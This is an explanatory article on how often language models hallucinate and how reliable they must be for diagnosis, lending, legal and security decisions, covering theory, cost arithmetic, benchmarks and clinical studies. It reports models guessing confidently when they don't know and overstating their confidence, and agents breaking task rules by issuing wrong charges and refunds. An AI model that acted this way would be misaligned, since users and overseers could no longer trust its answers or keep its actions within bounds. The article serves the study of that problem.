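# Language models in medical diagnosis, loan approval, court submissions, watch-listing and military targeting: how reliable each use must be

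## Hallucination, reliability and how much error a decision can bear

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state falsehoods as fact, an error that researchers call hallucination. How much harm this does depends on the decision the model is used for. A wrong date in a school essay loses the student a mark, but an invented test result in a patient's notes or an invented observation in a military target file can lead to someone's death. Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model is fit for such work. Reliability is broader and covers how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how bad its failures are.

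### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until its predictions fit a very large collection of writing. In post-training, they turn this base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Unless developers connect it to a search engine or a database, the model doesn't look up facts as it writes, and it produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, and just as fluently. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that this fluency makes errors harder to spot than in older models, which produced garbled output.

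Readers miss language models' falsehoods because the writing is fluent. The most developed explanation of why models produce them is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. The paper begins with a small test from May 2025, in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

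Errors in the training text are one possible cause, but Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from were true. Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Take a mixture, half of it true statements and half random false ones, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The rate at which this classifier goes wrong sets a floor under the rate at which the model generates errors:

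generated error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to make δ small, so the lower bound on the error rate depends mainly on the misclassification rate. A model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns it can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so when the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the classifier can do little better than chance, which raises the lower bound.

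A simpler form of the result concerns facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning borrows from an old statistical method that uses the share of items seen once to estimate the share not seen at all. Country capitals appear many times and cause almost no errors. This is a warning for anyone who relies on a model, because the details that matter in a case file, such as a patient's dose or an applicant's missed payment, are much more like birthdays than capitals.

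The theorem covers only base models. An assistant can decline to answer or hand the case to a person, which a base model mostly cannot do. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that finished assistants still guess because of how they are graded. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose Model A admits uncertainty whenever it is unsure, and Model B is identical except that it always guesses. Model B will score higher because some of its guesses will be right. Developers who select models by these scores will keep choosing Model B, much as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers teaches students to answer every question.

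OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

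*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, proposes reducing hallucination by penalising wrong answers and stating the scoring in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. With a penalty of k points, the threshold is k/(1 + k). A trivia game might set k at zero, while a question about the load limit of a lift would need a very large k.

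The pretraining result is mathematical and holds as far as its assumptions do. The claim that grading encourages guessing depends on how developers respond to incentives, and the support for it is less direct. Kalai and colleagues found that the great majority of popular benchmarks grade answers as simply right or wrong. They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, in which each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell in all four, but so did accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of a finished model's guessing it causes. Web search helps with facts that somebody has published, but some questions have no available answer, and on those a model must either abstain or make something up.

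### What counts as a hallucination and what does not

Researchers have not settled on one definition of hallucination. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines it as any statement that a model makes without qualification and that a competent expert judges incoherent, wrong or unverified. Alansari and Luqman divide hallucinations into intrinsic, which contradict the source document, and extrinsic, which add something the source does not contain. An extrinsic addition may be true. In their example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, which the reference text does not mention.

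For consequential decisions, it is useful to define a hallucination as a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in its sources. Unsupported statements count even when they happen to be true, because the model was still guessing. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, applies this strictly to software that reads invoices, bank statements and loan papers. If a figure is illegible and the system fills in a plausible one from context, Lonkar does not count the result as a correct reading. A lender who later has to justify a decision based on that figure has nothing on the page to support it.

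Three other failures look similar from outside but need different repairs. First, the model may accurately report input that is stale or wrong, such as a credit file that still shows a debt the applicant paid off last year. Verification catches this only if it uses an independent source; a reviewer who checks the same credit file will find that the model quoted it correctly. Second, the model may have every fact right but weigh the facts differently for applicants of different races. Fact-checking can't reveal this bias, so someone has to compare outcomes across groups. Third, a well-founded prediction may turn out wrong. A forecaster who has good grounds for giving a 90% chance of rain will still see a dry day one time in ten. The way to judge such forecasts is by their calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the forecaster is right.

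What a hallucination would look like varies with the document:

- In a diagnosis, it would be a symptom, test result or treatment guideline that the model reports and that does not exist.
- In a loan file, it would be an income figure or a missed payment that appears in none of the documents before the lender.
- In a brief, the written argument a lawyer files with a court, it would be a citation to a judgment that no court ever gave, or a quotation missing from a real one.
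- In a watch-list nomination, by which an official proposes a person for a list of suspected terrorists, it would be a meeting or a journey that no intelligence report records.
- In a target file, it would be a military use of a building that no sensor or informant observed.

### Two kinds of error, two kinds of use

Many of these decisions are about whether to flag a case as an illness, a bad credit risk or a threat. A false positive flags a case that should not be flagged, such as a healthy patient whom a test marks as ill, and a false negative misses a case that should be. A single overall error rate doesn't show how many errors are of each kind, though the two usually affect different people and do different amounts of harm. When the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly of the kind sought, is very low, even an accurate tool can raise mostly false alarms.

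The same model can be used for decision support, where it advises and a person decides, or for automated decisions, where its output takes effect without anyone's approval. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a clerk who approves four hundred recommendations an hour is hardly making decisions. Lonkar therefore wants organisations to measure how well review works instead of assuming that it does, and lists four possible outcomes when a person checks an output: the reviewer corrects an error, lets an error through, changes a right answer to a wrong one, or refers an unclear case to someone else. Organisations need records of all four to know how much the review helps.

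### When automation pays

Suppose an organisation can either act on a model's outputs directly or pay someone to review each one first. Reviewing a case costs c, and an uncaught error causes a loss of L. The error rate is e_m without review and e_h after it.

The expected cost per case is e_m × L with automation, and c + e_h × L with review. Automation is the cheaper course when

e_m × L < c + e_h × L

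and moving the error terms to one side gives

(e_m − e_h) × L < c

The left-hand side is the harm that review prevents in an average case, and the right-hand side is what the review costs. Lonkar proves the same condition in another form, starting from the probability that an output is correct.

A model's accuracy alone does not determine whether a person should check its output, because the decision also depends on what errors and checking cost. For example, a company might receive 1,000 letters a day and use a model to send each to the right department. The model misdirects 3% of them, and a clerk who checks every letter, at $2 each, reduces that to 0.5%. If each misdirected letter costs the company $60 in delay and apology, automation without review costs 30 × $60 = $1,800 a day. Review costs $2,000 in wages plus 5 × $60 for the remaining errors, or $2,300, so the company should automate.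 If the letters are legal notices with deadlines and each error costs $200, automation costs $6,000 a day and review costs $3,000, so the company should use the clerk. Review is cheaper when an error costs more than $2 ÷ 0.025 = $80, where 0.025 is the reduction in the error rate.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, describes an experiment in which a full check of a draft took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours. Checking everything therefore saved time once the error rate passed 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer, itself a language model, roughly followed this arithmetic, but it almost always checked either every line or none, even though partial checks would have been worth something. The result is not direct evidence about human reviewers, but it shows that a reviewer can have the right figures and still allocate its checking badly.

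The effort of review varies as much as the harm from error. Comparing an extracted account number with the page it came from takes seconds. Checking a recommendation that rests on judgement can take almost as long as making the decision afresh, in which case the model saves little work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI in regulated firms, treats this burden as limiting deployment more than the frequency of errors does. It advises buyers to ask vendors whether a system can signal its own mistakes and whether a reader can trace its citations. If a model's confidence is well calibrated, the organisation can apply the rule case by case, automating the confident outputs and sending the doubtful ones to a person. The right cut-off depends on L and c, so it will differ from task to task.

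The rule is easy to misuse, most seriously when reviewers are bad, because it compares two ways of using a model and leaves out the option of not using it. Suppose the clerk in the example is tired and reduces errors only from 3% to 2.5%. Even at $200 an error, review then prevents $1 of harm per letter and costs $2, so under the rule the company should automate without review. But the calculation establishes only that this clerk's review is a waste of money. Without review, the company still loses $6 per letter to misdirection, and it may do better to train its clerks or sort the post by hand.

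L is hard to determine. When false positives and false negatives do different amounts of harm, the reduction in each error rate has to be multiplied by the harm from that error, and the two results added. L also depends on whose losses are counted. A lender that counts only its own will assign a low L to wrongly refusing a good applicant, since the applicant bears most of that harm. Redress, a procedure through which the affected person can have a wrong decision corrected, lowers L if it is quick and effective, but not if the person never learns of the decision or is dead.

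Some harms cannot be priced, and an average is the wrong way to assess them. Lonkar proposes adding hard limits to the cost calculation. The organisation sets a maximum error rate for each critical item in advance, and a system that exceeds any of these limits may not run without review, however well it does elsewhere. The supporting proof shows that, for any weighted average, one can construct a system that fails completely on a critical item and still outscores one that does moderately well on everything.

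### Why a low error rate is hard to demonstrate

Both the cost rule and the hard limits require knowing the model's error rate, which must be very low for high-stakes uses. With a perfect reviewer (e_h = 0), the cost rule permits automation only when e_m is below c/L. If a review costs $20 and an uncaught error costs $20 million, the model must err less than once in a million cases, which would be hard to show.

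If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged fellow surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations without complications to use this formula. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

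Showing that a model errs less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials; Lonkar puts the exact figure at 2,995. Showing that it errs less than once in a million takes about three million. A team that graded 100 cases a day would finish the smaller test in a month and the larger one in 82 years. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate that a limit of one failure in a billion requires three billion runs. These totals all assume that no errors occur. A single error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the smaller test would then need about 4,700 cases.

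The formula also overstates the model's reliability unless the trials are independent and resemble the cases the model will meet in use. Ten pages from one bank statement, for example, are not ten independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case even slight correlation between failures can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. Tests for hallucination are especially prone to these problems because hallucinations cluster around rare facts, so 3,000 correct answers about capital cities would not show how often the model gets birthdays wrong. Test results also go out of date. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a test of a self-driving car supports a claim only about the software version tested, and that frequent updates can make the necessary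 testing infeasible. The same difficulty arises with language models, because developers replace them often.

Testing more heavily on the inputs where a model tends to fail can reduce the number of runs needed to measure a low failure rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on huge numbers of variations of school arithmetic problems and found that failures clustered on a few inputs. For example, gpt-oss-20b got most versions of a problem about juggling balls right, and 82% of its failures were on versions containing the fraction 2/7. The researchers learned where failures clustered, sampled those regions heavily and then corrected for the imbalance, which cut the number of runs they needed by a factor of up to 156. The method also distinguished between models with similar ordinary scores. On one problem, two models that were both more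 than 99.9% accurate failed at rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

The method depends on a tester who can generate cases at will and knows the right answer to each. This is possible in arithmetic, but patients, borrowers and suspects cannot be generated from a template, and experts may disagree about the right answer. Lonkar therefore treats the answer key as a measurement with its own errors. If the key is wrong once in 200 cases, the test cannot establish that a model errs less than once in 1,000, however many cases it includes.

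## How often current models guess, vary and misjudge their own answers

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures, on a larger scale, the kind of wrong guessing that DeepSeek-V3 did with a birthday. The benchmark, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests factual recall in six fields, including health and law. The leading models' results differ greatly and are easy to misread.

### Guessing

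The benchmark defines a model's hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

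None of these figures is an overall error rate. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 11% of the rest, or about 4.6% of all questions. It left the remaining 37% or so blank or partly answered.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79% | 59% | 12–21% |
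| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

The approximate figures follow from the firm's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The range for GPT-6.2 Astra follows from its rank, since only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. In the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon until k reaches nearly 3, after which Carbon scores higher, although it can answer far fewer questions correctly. Fable is therefore the better choice for a student revising for a quiz, and Carbon for a pharmacist who might act on a wrong dose and can look up whatever the model leaves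 blank.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, lower than that of any Anthropic or OpenAI model in the table. The rate also depends on the model's settings. Carbon's was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort, so an organisation needs results for the configuration it will use.

Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 now has a net score of 67 on a version without the questions that had become too easy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

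These results are less relevant to work in which the model reads a patient's notes or a bank statement, because it is given the facts and makes different mistakes. A good overall score also does not guarantee a good score in a particular field. In an earlier round of results, the top models in the six fields came from three different companies, and Artificial Analysis advised users to choose a model for their specific task.

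### False premises in the question

Sometimes the falsehood comes from the user. For *AdversaRiskQA*, Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 questions about health, finance and law that each contain a false statement. A typical question opens with "As we know", states the falsehood and then asks about something related. The model passes if its reply would make clear to a reader that the statement was false. GPT-5-mini graded the replies, and its grades matched those of human graders on 90–95% of a sample.

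GPT-5 ranked first of the six models in the initial count, exposing 90% of the falsehoods. It did worst on advanced finance questions, at 82%, and advanced health questions, at 87%. The five open models averaged between 69% and 78%, but many of their failures were blank or garbled replies. When the researchers dropped the questions that produced these replies, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B came first with 95% and GPT-5 second with 91%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B still missed nearly half of the falsehoods in advanced finance.

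The test is strict because a model that answers the question correctly still fails if it does not correct the false premise. One prompt contained the false claim that police may demand identification from anyone without a reason, followed by a question about who authorises a search warrant. Five of the six models did not correct the claim. In longer answers, one model, Qwen3-30B, gave almost the same number of correct facts with a false premise (7.70 per answer) as without one (7.65), so the premise mostly did not affect the rest of the answer.

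That is only slightly reassuring in a hospital. If a doctor wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together and asks only about the dose, correcting that belief matters more than giving the dose.

The samples are too small for fine comparisons. GPT-5 missed three of 50 basic law questions (a score of 94%) and four of 50 advanced ones (92%). The researchers also used GPT-5 to write many of the factual statements, which may have raised its scores. OpenAI has since released several more models, and these results don't show how they would perform.

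### Repeating the same task

One run of a test can't show whether a model would get the same result the next day. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied this in agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. The researchers, all at Princeton University, drew on the engineering of aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars to divide reliability into four dimensions:

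- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is how well it keeps up its accuracy when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will succeed and when it will fail.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks the rules of its task, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

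The study uses twelve measures in all. The one for consistency of outcomes starts from p, the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. The variance of a success-or-failure result is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. Dividing the variance by 1/4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1:

consistency on one task = (2p − 1)²

The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt five tasks five times. Agent A always completes four of the tasks and never completes the fifth, so p is always 1 or 0, and its consistency is 1. Agent B completes each task in four of its five attempts, so p is 0.8, and its consistency is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Both have an accuracy of 80%. A company could give an employee the one task that Agent A fails, but Agent B might fail at any of the five.

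Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard constraint, much as Lonkar does with critical items.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They ran every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, so that any remaining variation came from the computing itself. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail at random and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing.

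Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task.

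In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats but, oddly, many did worse when the researchers only rephrased the instructions. In a bank, this could mean that two applicants with the same finances get different answers because their loan officers worded the question differently.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. The agents improved less at telling their own successes from their failures. They generally got better at this on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and most of their violations did little harm. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

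The evidence is narrow. Neither benchmark involves diagnosis, lending decisions, court papers, watch lists or targeting, and the study used only one agent design for each. The airline results rest on 26 tasks, because earlier research had found errors in 24 of the original 50. When Rabanser and colleagues put the faulty tasks back, the agents looked worse calibrated, since faulty answer keys marked correct answers wrong and made confident agents look overconfident. A language model judged the safety violations, adding its own errors to the results. The study also predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it can't show whether the newest models are more consistent.

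Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent acts on its own, the more reliable it should have to be. This is their main recommendation, and it doesn't depend on the exact scores. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person who checks its work can catch the errors. The same agent would be unacceptable if its outputs took effect directly. The researchers suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial into real use.

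### Automating only the confident cases

In selective automation, the model decides only the cases it is confident about. This can cost less than reviewing every case or automating every case, but only if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

In the earlier example, a company receives 1,000 legal notices a day, and full automation costs $6,000 a day while full review costs $3,000. Suppose the model is confident about 700 notices and misdirects 7 of them, and the clerk checks the other 300, which contain the remaining 23 errors. The clerk catches five errors in six and so misses about 4. The company then pays for 11 errors at $200 each and 300 checks at $2 each, or about $2,800. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 700 notices would contain 21 errors instead of 7, and the daily cost would be about $5,100.

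To help the company choose which letters to check, a model must be well calibrated and must also discriminate, which means giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives the company no way to choose.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, compared more than ten ways of estimating confidence. They collected 347,496 answers, with written reasoning, from six open models to questions in medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. The models had between 4 and 33 billion parameters, and all were far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

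They measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The best method, a separate classifier that reads the model's whole reasoning as text, averaged 0.672. The split into confident and doubtful letters in the legal notices example would score 0.74, so even that modest saving requires better discrimination than any of these methods achieved on average.

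Calibration was also poor. Even the best method's confidence scores differed from the actual accuracy of the answers by about 15 percentage points on average, and no method came first on both measures. Asking the model how confident it was gave the worst calibration, with a gap of 28 points. On one large set of medical exam questions, nearly every method's scores had little to do with whether the answer was right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn against using such scores to approve outputs in medicine, finance or law without human oversight.

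Larger models may do better, since Rabanser and colleagues found gains in calibration. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also left out the common method of asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, because long reasoning makes it take a lot of computation.

### A limit on errors among accepted answers

An organisation can make some use of a weak confidence score if it tracks how the accepted answers turn out. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. The paper's example is a hospital that runs a small medical model on its own computers, under a contract that allows no more than 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses, unsafe drug uses and citations to guidelines.

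The method considers several possible confidence cut-offs and keeps a running score for each, which starts at 1. Whenever an answer clears the cut-off, the method multiplies the score by a number slightly above 1 if the answer passes the check, and by a number well below 1 if it fails. For a 5% limit, suitable numbers are 1.025 and 0.525. If exactly 5% of answers fail, the score stays level on average, because

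0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1

If more than 5% fail, the score tends to shrink. When a cut-off's failure rate is 5% or more, its score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by a theorem known as Ville's inequality. A score of 20 is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Reaching 20 takes 122 passes in a row, and each failure cancels the gain from about 26 passes. The required score is higher when the method tests several cut-offs at once. The method then uses the most permissive cut-off that has qualified, and releases nothing if none has.

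The simple 3/n bound applies to a number of trials chosen in advance, but this guarantee holds however often the hospital checks the results. The hospital can therefore monitor every answer as it comes.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight sets of questions with small specialist models, and left out commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Three of the sets come from medicine, finance and law:

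| Questions | Model | Failure rate with no filter | Limit | Share released | Failure rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedQA) | Fleming-R1 | 31.5% | 20% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| Financial reports (TAT-QA) | Fin-R1 | 25.7% | 20% | 49.9% | 8.2% |
| Court holdings (CaseHOLD) | Saul-7B | 34.0% | 25% | 49.8% | 20.3% |

The method never exceeded its limit in 480 runs across the eight sets. It also stayed within the limit in 16 tests where the researchers arranged the questions in deliberately difficult orders, but in 9 of them it did so by releasing nothing.

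The limits in the table are far looser than the 5% in the hospital's contract, and few hospitals would accept a medical assistant that was wrong in 11% of its released answers. The mathematical guarantee allows the failure rate to exceed the limit slightly, by a margin that shrinks as the model releases more answers. It assumes that higher-confidence answers fail no more often than lower-confidence ones, that the organisation updates the model only between rounds, and that the failure rate at a given confidence doesn't drift too far. The guarantee covers the released answers as a group, so the failures could all fall on patients with the same rare disease.

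The guarantee also depends on an automatic check that gives a definite result, and it doesn't cover errors the check misses. If the check is fast enough to run before release, the organisation can withhold every answer that fails, so the method is most useful when the result comes later. A program can look up whether a cited judgment exists, but a hospital may take months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and may never find out if the patient doesn't come back.

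## Diagnosis: models tested against doctors and alongside them

Researchers can avoid the long wait for a confirmed diagnosis by testing models on old cases that doctors eventually solved. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models this way, using published case histories and the charts of real emergency patients, and compared the models with hundreds of doctors.

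### Published case histories

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes case conferences, in which doctors work through a difficult real case before revealing the diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on them since the 1950s. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 143 of these cases from 2021 to 2024. They asked it for a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of illnesses the patient might have. Two doctors scored each list from 0 (nothing close to the correct diagnosis) to 5 (the exact diagnosis was on the list).

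The right diagnosis was somewhere in the list in 78.3% of cases and in first place in 52%. A doctor who has run out of ideas can use a list with the right answer in fourth place, because tests can rule out the first three, but a system that acted alone on its first choice would have been wrong in almost half of these cases. The share rises to 97.9% if lists with a very close or merely helpful suggestion also count, but that standard is too lenient to show whether a patient would have received the right treatment.

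The cases are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. It found the diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and in 73.5% of the later ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but the percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out that memory helped with the earlier ones.

The model also chose the right next test in 87.5% of the cases where the question applied, and an unhelpful one in 1.5%. These figures don't include unnecessary tests it might add. Peter Brodeur said in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model can name the right illness and still suggest unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm.

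In a further experiment on five written cases about treatment decisions, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, against 34% for doctors using ordinary reference sources. In a letter replying to the study, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that the 55-point gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. Marking schemes that give points for each item mentioned do tend to favour long answers, and busy doctors write short ones. On a measure closer to patient safety, the share of dangerous "cannot-miss" illnesses included in a first list of possible diagnoses, o1-preview had a median of 92%, not significantly better than the doctors' result.

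### Emergency patients and the human error rate

The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, explains the method in more detail. The researchers randomly selected patients from a two-week period who had come to the emergency room and then been admitted to a general ward or intensive care. They took the text of each patient's record at triage (when a nurse first assessed how urgent the case was), after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission.

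The o1 model and two senior hospital doctors read the same text, and each listed up to five diagnoses. Software put the lists into a uniform format, and two other doctors graded them without knowing who or what had written them. The blinding worked, as one grader answered "can't tell" about the source of 84% of the lists and the other about 94%. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

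| Moment | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

At triage, the model missed a third of the diagnoses, while the doctors missed 45% and 50% from the same notes. The existing rate of human error is the right comparison because a patient who goes without the model's opinion gets a doctor's opinion instead. A hospital that rejected a tool for missing a third of diagnoses and relied on people who missed half would leave its patients worse off.

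Doctors' error rates vary greatly with the case and the information available. By the time patients were admitted, the same two doctors were missing only 21% and 30% of diagnoses, and the model's lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients. These figures also don't measure how often patients leave hospital with a wrong diagnosis. That rate should be lower, since a doctor who guesses wrong at triage can examine the patient, order tests and reconsider. Comparing a model's error rate with a general figure for human error is therefore of little use. A fair test gives the model and the doctors the same patients and the same information, as this one did.

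The doctors in the study were still at a disadvantage, because they had only the text. A doctor at the bedside can see how distressed the patient is, hear the breathing and look at the scans themselves. The triage record also included the nurse's presumed diagnosis, and later records included the treating doctors' assessments. The model was therefore giving a second opinion, and its score doesn't show how well it would do if it assessed the patient first.

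A larger limitation is that everyone in the sample was ill enough to be admitted. The experiment therefore can't show how often the model would raise a false alarm about someone who could safely go home, or whether it would catch a heart attack in someone the staff were about to discharge. An accompanying commentary in *Science*, which allenlimd quotes, warns that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor". Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency staff mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do at once and where to send the patient, and that naming the illness is often secondary.

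### Newer models

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December, so both are old by late 2026. Their successors mostly score higher in tests, which also show more clearly what still has to be done after a correct diagnosis.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of three possible illnesses, one picks the tests, one argues against the favoured diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the work. In October 2026 Microsoft announced that the system had diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). Doctors who were free to look things up diagnosed about 36%. In one case a patient had weak legs, frequent falls, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders. MAI-DxO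 linked the gum problems to an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy.

The doctors in the comparison were generalists, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). A generalist would often call in a specialist for such a patient, so the gap between the system and real care is probably smaller than 47 points.

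Tests on ordinary illnesses are a better guide to everyday use. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 fictional primary-care cases in Polish for *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*. The models and eight doctors had to question a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis and a plan. Other doctors then rated the plans.

| | Intended diagnosis ranked first | Match with the intended diagnosis or a listed alternative | Treatment plan rated poor or very poor |
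|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 82.0% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 78.7% | 20.7% |
| Eight doctors | 57.0% | 85.0% | 26.3% |

All four models beat the doctors at naming the intended illness. When alternatives that the case writers considered reasonable also counted as correct, the doctors did better than two of the models, so many of the doctors' "errors" were reasonable answers. The doctors' treatment ratings are more worrying, because a poor plan can hurt a patient whether or not the diagnosis is right.

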